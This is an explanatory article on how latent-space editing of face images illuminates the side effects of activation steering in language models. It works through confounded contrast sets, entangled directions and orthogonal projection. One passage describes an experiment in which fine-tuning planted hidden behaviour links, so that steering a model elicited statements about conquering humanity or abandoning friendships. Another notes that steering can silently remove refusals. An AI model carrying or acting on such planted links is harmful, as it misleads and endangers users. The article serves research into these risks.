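# What latent editing of images teaches about the side effects of activation steering

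## What do latent editing of images and activation steering have in common?

Latent editing changes a computer-generated picture by changing the numbers from which a neural network draws it. Activation steering changes what a language model writes by changing the numbers it computes while writing. Both methods usually take a long list of these numbers, add a second list of the same length, and let the network continue from the result. This can put a smile on a face or make a hostile sentence end as a declaration of love. Image researchers had been doing this for about eight years before it became popular for language models, and they noticed early that the addition tends to change other things as well. How far their experience applies to activation steering depends on how similar the two methods are.

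### Image generators and their codes

These generators turn a *latent code*, a list of perhaps 100 or 512 numbers, into an image. Nearby codes give similar images, so a gradual change in the code gives a gradual change in the image.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced one design, the *variational autoencoder* or VAE. It consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder takes a picture and gives a range of plausible codes for it; the decoder takes a code and rebuilds the picture. Training maximises

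E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the picture, z the code, q(z|x) the encoder's range of codes and p(x|z) the decoder's range of pictures. The first term rewards faithful rebuilding. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's codes stray from p(z), a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve centred on zero in every dimension). The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains the need for the penalty: without it, codes can collapse into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them. An edit that landed in such a gap would have no reason to give a sensible face.

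The other design is the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, and a second, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data. The two train against each other until the discriminator can no longer tell generated pictures from real ones. The random numbers are the latent code, and the designer picks their distribution in advance. A standard GAN has no encoder, so anyone who wants to edit a real photograph must first find a code that reproduces it.

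### What a language model holds while it writes

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, for each token position. The list begins as a representation of the token alone. Each layer computes an update from this list and the lists at earlier positions, then adds it to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

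An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Unlike a latent code, which is the starting point of a picture, an activation is an intermediate result of a computation. Steering changes this result, and the remaining layers compute with the altered numbers.

### The same sum in both

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, write the image edit as

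z' = z + αn.

The language-model edit has the same form:

h' = h + αv.

Here z is a latent code, h is an activation, n and v are directions, and α is the strength. A *steering vector* is a direction added to a language model's activations.

The simplest recipe for a direction is the *difference of means*. It needs a contrast set, meaning one group of examples with the attribute and one without. For a smile, *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) passes 2,000 smiling and 2,000 unsmiling faces through the encoder, averages the codes of each group and subtracts one average from the other. Adding the result to the code of an unsmiling man, a tenth at a time, brings on the smile by degrees. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define the language-model version in the same way:

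v = (average activation on prompts with the target) − (average activation on prompts without it),

with all activations from one layer and one position, typically the last token of the prompt. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used steering method, is this same subtraction, as *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) notes. The recipe remains in use: *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) gets a vector for brevity by comparing instructions that end in a request for a short answer with instructions that do not.

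For example, suppose codes had only two numbers, averaging (0.9, 0.3) for smiling faces and (0.1, 0.1) for unsmiling ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (0.8, 0.2). The subtraction doesn't identify which number represents the smile, so adding this direction to a code also raises the second number by 0.2, whatever that number represents.

Another way to find the edit direction n, used by Shen and colleagues, is to train a linear classifier to separate codes with an attribute from codes without it, and take the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. They expect addition to work because they assume that an attribute's score is linear in the code, equal to λnᵀz, a constant times the code's signed distance from the boundary. Since nᵀ(z + αn) = nᵀz + α, the edit raises the score by λα. The assumption holds roughly. Their classifiers for pose, smile, age,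 gender and eyeglasses were right at least 95% of the time on clear-cut faces, but between 75% and 90% of the time on the full set of 480,000 random faces.

### From word arithmetic to steering vectors

Vector arithmetic with meanings began in text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained networks that assign a vector to every word, and tested them on 19,544 analogy questions. In the famous example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "queen". The search for the closest word leaves out the words in the question, one of which could otherwise be closest. The arithmetic often failed. In a comparison of models with 640-number vectors, the best score on questions of meaning was 55%, though the marking counted synonyms as errors.

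Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied the same vector arithmetic to the latent codes of GAN-generated faces. The results were unstable with one example per concept but became stable when they averaged the codes of three. They also made a "turn" vector from the averaged codes of faces looking left and right, and used it to rotate other faces. Arithmetic on the pixels themselves produced only a noisy overlap of the images.

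Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, replaced the handful of chosen examples with the 202,599 photographs of CelebA, each labelled for 40 attributes such as bangs or pale skin. They trained their network, a cross between a VAE and a GAN, on the pictures alone, and used the labels only afterwards, to sort codes into groups for the difference of means. Larsen and colleagues already warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

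The artist and researcher Tom White named the best-known direction, the "smile vector". In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed it for both a VAE and a GAN. He also ran an online service that added smiles to faces or removed them. An early version also made faces look more male when it removed a smile.

In 2022, Subramani and colleagues steered a text-generating language model by adding vectors to its activations, but they had to find each vector by gradient descent, a search that adjusts the numbers step by step. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues instead computed the vector by subtraction, as the image researchers had done. They cite the smile direction of Larsen and White as the most famous precedent from image generation. Their method, Activation Addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as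 "Love" and "Hate", records the activations just before a chosen layer, and subtracts the second set from the first. It multiplies the difference by a strength, usually below 15, and adds the result at the same layer while the model processes a user's prompt. The remaining layers then run on the changed activations. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, a model continued the words "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

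Their contrast set had one example on each side, whereas Larsen and colleagues averaged over thousands. With one example per side, the difference of means is just the difference between the two prompts' activations, so the vector includes everything that distinguishes the prompts. Later steering work mostly went back to averaging. More recently, *SHIFT* (2026) brought activation steering from language models back to image generation, applying it inside diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step.

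### A vocabulary for side effects

Shen and colleagues observe that old people are more likely than young people to wear eyeglasses, and an edit that ages a face may also add glasses. Similarly, in text, *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) deals with edits that give a model's answers a particular style but may make them less truthful.

| Term | Meaning | Ageing a face | Changing a model's style |
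|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What the editor wants to change | Age | Style |
| Side effect | Any other change the edit causes | Eyeglasses appear | Answers become less truthful |
| Entanglement | Moving one attribute or behaviour also moves another | Age and eyeglasses move together | Style and truthfulness move together |
| Reader | A linear classifier that detects an attribute from a code or activation | Detects eyeglasses from the code | Detects truthful answers from activations |
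| Strength | The multiplier α | How far the code moves along the age direction | How far the activation moves along the style direction |

Two attributes are entangled when changing one also changes the other, but researchers often estimate entanglement from how much the attributes' directions overlap. *Balancing Stylization and Truth* finds that the style and truthfulness directions overlap more in the attention heads (components of a layer) that it classes as relevant than in the others. This is indirect evidence of entanglement, since overlapping directions need not produce a visible change.

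Image researchers have often used one vector both to detect an attribute and to produce it. Shen and colleagues turn a classifier into an editing direction. White does the reverse and classifies faces by the dot product of their codes with a difference of means, which was right 86% of the time on average over 40 attributes in a VAE. But success at one of these jobs doesn't prove that a vector will succeed at the other. In a GAN variant with an encoder, moving codes along the smile vector visibly changed smiles, but using the vector to detect smiles was right only 68% of the time, compared with 87% in the VAE. A poor encoder could account for some of that gap.

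### Where the comparison weakens

The designer of a GAN chooses the distribution of its codes and can therefore calculate when an edit has gone too far. White points out that nearly every random code in a 100-dimensional Gaussian space has a length close to 10. Shen and colleagues calculate that in 512 dimensions, fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary. VAE codes follow their chosen distribution less exactly, and White warns of "dead zones" that training did not cover.

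Nobody chose the distribution of a language model's activations, so Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had to estimate it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, they trained diffusion models on one billion activations. For a Llama model with about one billion parameters, their largest diffusion model had 3.3 billion parameters and modeled only one layer, and its samples still differed measurably from real activations. They also found that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation it modifies, and that strong steering pushes activations out of their natural range and damages fluency. To correct this, they use a technique from image editing, adding noise to the steered activation and then removing it with the diffusion model.

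Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. Intuitively, prompts form a countable set, so they reach only scattered points in a continuous space, and a steering shift almost never lands on one of them. By contrast, a GAN code after a modest edit is still one that could have been drawn from the Gaussian. But because the theorem only rules out exact matches, it applies equally to harmless and ruinous shifts and doesn't measure the damage.

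A GAN also makes its picture in one pass. Goodfellow and colleagues count the absence of feedback loops during generation among the advantages of their design, and it means that an edit to the code acts once. A language model writes a token, adds it to the text and reads the whole text again to write the next. In simplified notation, Mishra and colleagues describe steering as a recursion,

rᵢ = F(r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) + λv,

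where rᵢ is the activation at position i, sᵢ the token there, F the model's own computation and λ the strength. Every activation depends on the steered ones before it and on a token that steering may have changed, and then receives another dose of v. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that small changes can compound in this way into "oversteering", though it does so in support of a rival method that intervenes only once.

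Feedback can also work against the edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from their task and found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still on. This happened at a rate of 3.8%, and less often in smaller models. A face GAN can't correct itself this way because its generator doesn't take the image it produces as input.

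Checking the result is harder in text as well. One look at an edited picture nearly always shows whether a face has glasses. A language model's behaviour shows only on prompts that elicit it, so a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may answer a question about cooking just as before. To measure toxicity, Turner and colleagues had their steered models continue 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, scored each continuation automatically, and repeated the sampling five times. With Meta's OPT model, average toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. They needed a separate dataset to test whether general knowledge survived. Side effects can go unnoticed if nobody tests for them, and there are many behaviours to test. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) charted the effects of steering across 67 behaviours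 in three models. They found that side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering one behaviour may affect a second differently from how steering the second affects the first.

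## Why does a direction carry attributes nobody asked for?

An unwanted attribute can enter an edit through the contrast set or through the model's training. If the smiling faces in the contrast set include fewer men than the unsmiling ones, the difference between the two averages reflects gender as well as smiling. Training can also tie two attributes together, so that raising one raises the other however carefully a researcher has chosen the examples. The two causes are hard to tell apart from the output alone, but a better contrast set fixes only the first.

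### The smile vector and gender

The celebrity photographs in CelebA, from which White computed the smile vector, show many more smiling women than smiling men. Out of every 100 faces:

| | Male | Not male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17 | 31 | 48 |
| Not smiling | 25 | 27 | 52 |

So 17 of the 48 smiling faces are male, or 35%, against 25 of the 52 unsmiling ones, or 48%. A simple additive model makes it possible to work out what this does to the vector. Suppose that a face's code is a common starting point, plus a fixed vector S if the face smiles, plus a fixed vector M if it is male, plus individual differences that average out over many faces. The average smiling code is then the starting point plus S + 0.354M, and the average unsmiling code is the starting point plus 0.481M. The difference of means is

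v = S + (0.354 − 0.481)M ≈ S − 0.13M.

Adding v to a code adds a smile and removes about an eighth of the male vector, and subtracting v does the reverse. Real codes are only roughly additive, but the sign of the gender change matches the shift in White's online service.

More data would not have removed the bias. Averaging over many faces cancels individual differences but not the 13-point gap, which exists across the whole dataset, so the bias is the same with 2,000 photographs as with 200,000. Lowering the strength doesn't help much either, because it shrinks the smile and the gender shift by the same proportion.

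The same calculation gives a larger figure for open mouths. Of the 48 smiling faces, 36 have an open mouth (75%), against 12 of the 52 unsmiling ones (23%), so the smile vector contains about 0.52 of the open-mouth vector. White attributes the link between smiling and gender to sampling, since the women in CelebA happen to smile more, and the link between smiling and open mouths to how people smile for photographs. Subtraction leaves both correlations in the smile vector. Whether an open mouth counts as a side effect depends on what the editor wants, and anyone who wants a closed-mouth smile has to separate the two attributes.

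White's remedy was to copy faces from the under-represented groups until men and women made up equal shares of the smiling and the unsmiling faces, and then to average as before. This amounts to

v = ½[(smiling men − unsmiling men) + (smiling women − unsmiling women)],

where each term stands for the average code of that group. Each subtraction now compares faces of the same gender, so M cancels and S remains. In the example that White shows, the balanced vector removes a smile without making the face more male. Balancing smiles against open mouths likewise produced two vectors that White could apply separately and in different amounts.

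Balancing requires some faces with every combination of attributes. About 12% of CelebA's faces, or roughly 24,000 photographs, smile with a closed mouth, which is more than enough. If none did, there would be no examples of that combination to copy.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) took the same precaution when they built attribute vectors from CelebA for *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They tested whether a smile detector reacts to features that should not matter, such as a beard, by editing generated faces along a vector for each attribute and checking how the detector's score changed. A beard vector with some smile mixed into it would have made a fair detector look biased. So for each attribute other than smiling, they made smiling faces equally common among the faces with it and the faces without it. They also balanced gender, because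 many of the attributes correlate with it.

Without such balancing, vectors for different attributes come out correlated. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2016) computed vectors for 13 CelebA attributes from groups sorted by one label at a time. The vector for "attractive" correlated positively with the one for makeup and negatively with the one for male, and the vector for "bald" correlated positively with those for grey hair and eyeglasses. Hou and colleagues took this as a sign that the codes match human understanding. But under the additive model, the mix of attributes in each group would produce such correlations even if the underlying attribute vectors were perpendicular.

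Using a trained classifier instead of subtraction to find the direction doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024), when the target attribute correlates with being male in the training data, the classifier's boundary is biased too, and moving a latent code across it changes both attributes.

### When the extra attribute has no label

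VAE pictures tend to be blurry, and White also hoped to sharpen all of them by subtracting a vector computed from CelebA's "blurry" label. This made the pictures sharper but also brighter. White concluded that the people who labelled CelebA had been more inclined to call a dark picture blurry, so the vector for blur was partly a vector for darkness. White could not fix this by balancing, because CelebA has no brightness label to show which pictures to copy. Brightness can at least be measured from the pixels, but many attributes cannot, and an editor has to suspect a side effect before measuring it.

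The solution was to stop relying on labels. White took a large set of training pictures, blurred each one, encoded both the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracted one average from the other. Because every picture appears in both groups, once sharp and once blurred, the groups contain the same proportion of men, hats and dark backgrounds, and of attributes nobody thought to list. The resulting vector sharpened the pictures without brightening them.

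This only works if there is a procedure that changes the target and nothing else. A filter does this for blur, but White had no such filter for smiling. Text makes this easier because a researcher can write the same prompt with and without the target. To build the directions in their study of 67 behaviours, Ong and colleagues put each of about 50 prompts per behaviour into a shared template twice, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed.

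But a person or model rewriting a prompt changes it less exactly than a blur filter changes an image. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that the two sides of a contrast set often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format or task framing, and that the direction may then encode these differences instead of the target. Even a matched pair can repeat White's original mistake. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), which edits pictures by steering the text encoder of an image generator, gives the example of an age direction that also changes gender because it was computed from prompts about a young woman and an old man. The paper's remedy is to have a language model write balanced pairs and to average only over the tokens that express the target.

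### Topics and answer labels in language models

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately reproduced the sampling bias in a language model in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which steered models must include a given concept in their answers, and sorted the example instructions into five topics. They then built two contrast sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

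Xenos and colleagues computed their baseline direction by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for one concept. With the skewed set, this direction pointed mostly towards the topic. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. This score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well an answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. When they subtracted the topic component from the direction, the score rose to 0.583, so the planted topic explains essentially the whole loss. This experiment shows that the lesson from the smile vector also holds in language models, although the combined score doesn't measure how often the answers drifted to the planted topic.

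That subtraction required topic labels, which White lacked for brightness. Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that does without them. It measures how widely the activations for each concept scatter in every direction, and forms the matrix

A = (scatter of the target) − r × (average scatter of the other concepts),

where r is a weight. It keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along the leading eigenvectors of A, meaning the directions in which the target's activations scatter most relative to those of the others. Since topics vary within every concept, the topic component mostly drops out. On the skewed set this method scored 0.543, and its vector was almost perpendicular to the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.071. The method depends on the unwanted attribute varying in the comparison groups as well. If something occurred only together with the target,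 its scatter would count as part of the target's own and the filter would keep it.

A contrast set can also be confounded with the answer the model gives. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested a small Llama model on logic questions in which a statement either follows from a premise or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. They computed a steering vector as usual from the difference between the model's successes and its failures. Because the successes were nearly all entailments and the failures nearly all contradictions, the vector captured the difference between the two labels.

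The vector seemed to work perfectly on the contradiction questions. But applying it to questions the model already answered correctly cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because 298 of 500 answers turned into false contradictions. Further checks confirmed that the vector had little to do with reasoning. Steering only while the model wrote out its reasoning corrected no answers, but steering only at the answer word had the full effect. Simply raising the output score of the desired label gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests.

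Yuan and Vlachos mention balancing the successes and failures by label as a possible remedy. That would have been impossible for this model because it answered no contradictions correctly, just as smiling faces can't be balanced by mouth position if none of them has a closed mouth.

### Two ethical theories, almost the same vector

In CelebA the confounding was partial. It is complete when every example on one side of the contrast set shares a second property that no example on the other side has. This easily happens when a researcher compares prompts that contain a special instruction with prompts that do not.

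Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, examined such a case with two rival theories: Kantian deontology, in which the principle behind an act makes it right or wrong, and act utilitarianism, in which only the act's effect on well-being counts. For each theory, they compared a model's activations on moral dilemmas under an instruction to decide and give reasons with its activations under an instruction to do the same using the theory, which was named and defined. They used three methods, including the difference of means, to compute steering vectors from these differences in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families.

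The instructions differ in two respects, though. The second asks for a particular theory, but it also asks the model to apply a theory in the first place. If R is the activation change for "apply some theory", and K and U are the changes specific to Kant and to utilitarianism, the two vectors are roughly

v_K = R + K and v_U = R + U.

To find out how much R matters, Xu and Sun devised what they call the competing-target test. It compares a steering vector with the vector built in the same way for a rival target. A language model scored every steered response from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory, giving credit for applying the theory's reasoning and none for merely naming it. The *specificity* of the Kantian vector is

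(Kantian score when steering with v_K) − (Kantian score when steering with v_U),

and the test averages this with the corresponding figure for the utilitarian vector. An average below 1/12, or half a point on the six-point marking scheme, counts as too small to be useful. To check that the models could tell the theories apart at all, they also gave the instructions as ordinary prompts.

Prompting separated the theories clearly. On eight dilemmas not used to build the vectors, the difference between the two instructions on the same score averaged 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and on whether the instruction also defined the theory. The steering vectors hardly separated them. All six combinations of recipe and positive strength fell below the 1/12 margin in all three models. Across 32 dilemmas, the average specificity of the difference-of-means vectors was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo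 and 0.001 in Qwen. At the higher strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors gave word-for-word identical answers 5% to 31% of the time on the first eight dilemmas.

One dilemma concerns a teacher who suspects a student of cheating. Prompted to reason as a Kantian, OLMo wrote about universal laws and about treating the student with respect, and its utilitarian score dropped from 0.83 to zero. With either steering vector, it wrote about fairness and the school's procedures, nearly the same answer as without steering, and neither score changed.

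The geometry of the vectors explains the result. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a specific part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2.

If the two theories' vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, then d, which is half their difference, holds a share of (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.90, so the part specific to each theory made up 5% to 8%, and the two theories shared the other 92% to 95%. The shared part aligned more closely with the activation change from an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory than with the change from adding an irrelevant paragraph of similar length. Vectors for three other ethical theories also contained this shared part.

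Researchers usually compare a steering vector with no steering and with random vectors of the same length, but these comparisons cannot detect this fault. Suppose a Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20, of which 0.18 comes from the request to apply some theory and 0.02 from Kant's theory in particular. A random vector contains neither part and changes the score little, so the whole 0.20 looks like a Kantian effect. The utilitarian vector also contains the request and raises the Kantian score by 0.18, so subtracting its effect leaves only the 0.02 specific to Kant. In Xu and Sun's preliminary tests, three configurations passed the usual kind of check, including a comparison with random vectors, but all three had a specificity close to zero.

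The rival vector is a fair control only if the request is equally strong in both vectors. If it is stronger in the Kantian vector, the Kantian specificity comes out too high and the utilitarian specificity too low. Xu and Sun report the average of the two because most of this error cancels out.

Vectors built from instructions aren't always interchangeable. When the same researchers used this procedure for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5. If the vectors are equally long, the formula above puts the specific part at 25% to 40% of the squared length. Each vector moved the answers towards its own tone. At twice the length of the measured activation difference, the average specificity was between 0.22 and 0.28, about a quarter to four tenths of what prompting achieved.

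The results for the ethical vectors call for caution. In the main experiment the vectors were weak, adding at most a sixth to a half of the activation difference that the instruction produced, and none improved its own target enough to be useful on the new dilemmas. Even at full and double length, they failed to separate the theories in Llama and Qwen. In OLMo the double-length pair passed the margin, but only because the two vectors lowered the utilitarian score by different amounts, and the answers got worse. A second scoring model gave the same results as the first for which vectors passed, but the two models' ratings of how Kantian a given answer was agreed only weakly.

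Balancing the contrast set by copying prompts cannot help here, because no prompt in it calls for Kant without also calling for a theory. The request for a theory can instead be cancelled by subtracting activations under the utilitarian instruction from those under the Kantian one, which gives K − U. At its natural length, this direction recovered about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random vector the size of the original vectors. At larger strengths it recovered between a quarter and four tenths before the answers deteriorated, so removing the confound did not make steering as effective as prompting. Xu and Sun conclude that the instruction acts through its own tokens, which the model keeps attending to, and that no change at a single position reproduces this.

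### What training ties together

A GAN also learns correlations from its training photographs. If older people wear glasses more often in those photographs, a generator that put glasses on young and old people equally often would be easier for the discriminator to detect than one that matched their proportions. Shen and colleagues measured such correlations between attributes in their face GANs.

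The contrast set can inherit correlations the generator has learned when researchers take their examples from the generator itself. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) gives the example of glasses. Randomly generated faces with glasses are mostly of old men, and those without are mostly of young women, so the direction for glasses also points towards age and gender. The paper proposes applying White's remedy to generated faces by choosing samples so that the other attributes are balanced.

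However, a generative model can learn that two attributes are correlated and still be able to change one without the other. For example, a GAN may rarely generate young women with glasses but still be able to do so. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) considers a GAN trained on photographs in which hats and glasses often appear together, and finds a direction that adds glasses without adding a hat. Similarly, White's VAE was trained on CelebA, where women smile more than men, but balancing the contrast set was enough on its own to stop the smile vector from shifting gender.

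Balancing helps less when the photographs lack the needed combinations of attributes. Denton and colleagues declined to edit faces along CelebA's "male" attribute, partly because the celebrities in the dataset show a narrow range of gender expression. An edit would change many features at once that people conventionally read as signs of gender.

A stronger kind of link appears in an experiment on language models. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created links between unrelated behaviours by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material. They invented three characters with two behaviours each:

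| Character | Behaviour they steered towards | Behaviour they did not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics and quantum computing | Wants to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Urges people to give up human friendships |

For each character, they generated 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels, and mixed them with about as many words of ordinary web text. Then they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict this text. Afterwards, the model showed little or no sign of either behaviour when they asked it about its favourite tree or its ultimate goal.

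Next they computed a steering vector for one behaviour of each pair. For owls, they collected the model's responses when it was told to prefer owls and when it was told otherwise, for example to prefer eagles, and took the difference between the average activations. The instructions and questions were about animals, not trees. They added the vector at each of the model's 32 layers in turn, at various strengths. With the best layer and strength, steering towards owls made the model name the acacia as its favourite tree in 60% of answers. Steering towards quantum mechanics made it say it wanted to conquer the world in 90% of answers, and steering towards the rubber duck made it advise against human friendships in 70%.

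They repeated the procedure on the same Qwen model without the character documents, using the same responses as the contrast set and recomputing the vector from this model's activations. The second behaviour did not appear at any layer or strength they tested. Since the contrast set was the same, the coupling must have come from the fine-tuning.

Hahm and colleagues also checked whether the two behaviours simply had overlapping directions. They computed a vector for the second behaviour, removed its component from the steering vector, and steered again. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers for the three characters. One possible explanation is that steering towards owls activates what the later layers have learned about Acaciawl, which then produces the preference for acacias. Removing the second behaviour's component at the layer where the steering vector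 is added would not prevent this. Hahm and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the mechanism to future work.

The percentages are the highest from a large search, and each setting was judged on only ten answers, so they don't show what an average steering vector would do. The second behaviour appeared only in limited ranges of layers and strengths. The comparison with the model that had not seen the documents is more robust, since the same kind of search found nothing in that model. The documents also stated the links much more emphatically than ordinary text would. For example, the descriptions behind the Acaciawl documents specify that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. It is an open question whether ordinary training data creates comparable links.

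Steering was one of several ways to bring out the hidden behaviour. Instructing the fine-tuned model to adopt the first behaviour elicited the second in 56%, 47% and 45% of answers, compared with none in the original model. Further training on the first behaviour had a similar effect, but training on a related behaviour, such as preferring cats or eagles, elicited the second in at most 10% of answers. Because the side effect appears with an ordinary prompt as well as with a vector, a contrast set is unlikely to be the cause.

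### Finding out which one is to blame

Xenos and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the contrast set, while Hahm and colleagues kept the contrast set the same and changed the model's training. Side effects in language models can therefore come from either the contrast set or the training. The image studies are good evidence of confounding by the contrast set, but weaker evidence of lasting couplings, because balancing or choosing a better direction separated several of the attributes that the training data had linked.

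Someone steering another company's model can rarely retrain it without the suspect documents, but rebuilding the contrast set is much easier. If the side effect disappears once both groups contain equal shares of the suspected attribute, as the gender shift did for White, the old contrast set caused it. If it persists, the cause may be the training or another unnoticed difference between the groups, such as the brightness of the photographs. Matched pairs make such a difference less likely because they balance many attributes at once.

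No choice of examples will undo a coupling that the model learned in training, but changing the model might. Hahm and colleagues trained their model to avoid the unwanted second behaviour before fine-tuning it on the first, and the second then stayed at 0% for all three characters. They did not test this method with steering, and it worked only because they already knew which behaviour to suppress.

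That behaviour could be hard to find by reading the training data. In another experiment, one set of documents linked behaviour A to behaviour B, another linked B to C, and no document mentioned A and C together. Fine-tuning on A still brought out C in 64% to 100% of answers. In the Ducky case, a model trained to explain science like a rubber duck also began recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates.

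## Does making two directions orthogonal stop them interfering?

If the direction for age points partly towards glasses, an editor can subtract that part without collecting new examples for the contrast set or retraining the model. The two directions are then *orthogonal*, or perpendicular, meaning that their dot product is zero. This subtraction works well in some face generators and fails in others, depending on whether the vector that produces an attribute is also the vector that detects it.

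### Projection in a face generator

Shen and colleagues built the subtraction into their face-editing method, InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, a GAN trained on celebrity photographs, partly because it rarely produces glasses. A separate network scored each face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. Its scores are unreliable for ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones, so they kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces for each attribute. They trained a linear support vector machine on 70% of these to separate the two groups with a flat boundary, or hyperplane. The attribute's direction n is perpendicular to that boundary.

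For several attributes at once, their assumption that a score equals λnᵀz becomes

s = ΛNᵀz,

where s lists the scores, the columns of N are the directions, and Λ is a diagonal matrix holding the constants λ. The numbers in a random code z are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the covariance matrix of the scores is

ΛNᵀNΛ.

Its entry for attributes i and j is λᵢλⱼnᵢᵀnⱼ. Dividing by the two standard deviations, λᵢ and λⱼ, leaves nᵢᵀnⱼ, the cosine similarity of the two directions. The model therefore predicts that two attributes correlate across random faces exactly as much as their directions overlap, and that they vary independently only if the directions are perpendicular. The measured values come close to this:

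| Attributes | Cosine similarity of directions | Correlation of scores across the 500,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The positive directions here are older, male and wearing glasses. Pose and smile were nearly perpendicular to the other directions. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer study of the same method, found similar correlations in PGGAN's training photographs, so the overlap between the directions reflects what the generator learned from its data.

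To change attribute 1 while keeping attribute 2 constant, Shen and colleagues replace n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂.

The subtracted term is the projection of n₁ onto n₂, the part of the first direction that points along the second. Moving a code by α along the new direction leaves the second score unchanged, because λ₂α(n₂ᵀn₁ − n₁ᵀn₂) is zero. The first score still changes by λ₁α[1 − (n₁ᵀn₂)²]. For age and gender, 1 − 0.49² is 0.76, so about three quarters of the ageing effect remains, and a somewhat larger α restores the rest. Keeping several attributes constant requires subtracting the projection onto the whole space that their directions span. Subtracting the projections one at a time is not enough when those directions overlap, because removing the part along one can bring back some of the part along another.

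In the example faces, the original age direction made faces look male as they aged, while the projected direction aged them with little change in gender. The original glasses direction also changed age and gender, and removing its age and gender components left an edit that added only the glasses. But the method protects only the attributes the editor lists. In one edited face from the longer study, the hair blended into the background, and the study suggests using a further direction for the background to prevent this.

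### When the directions are already perpendicular

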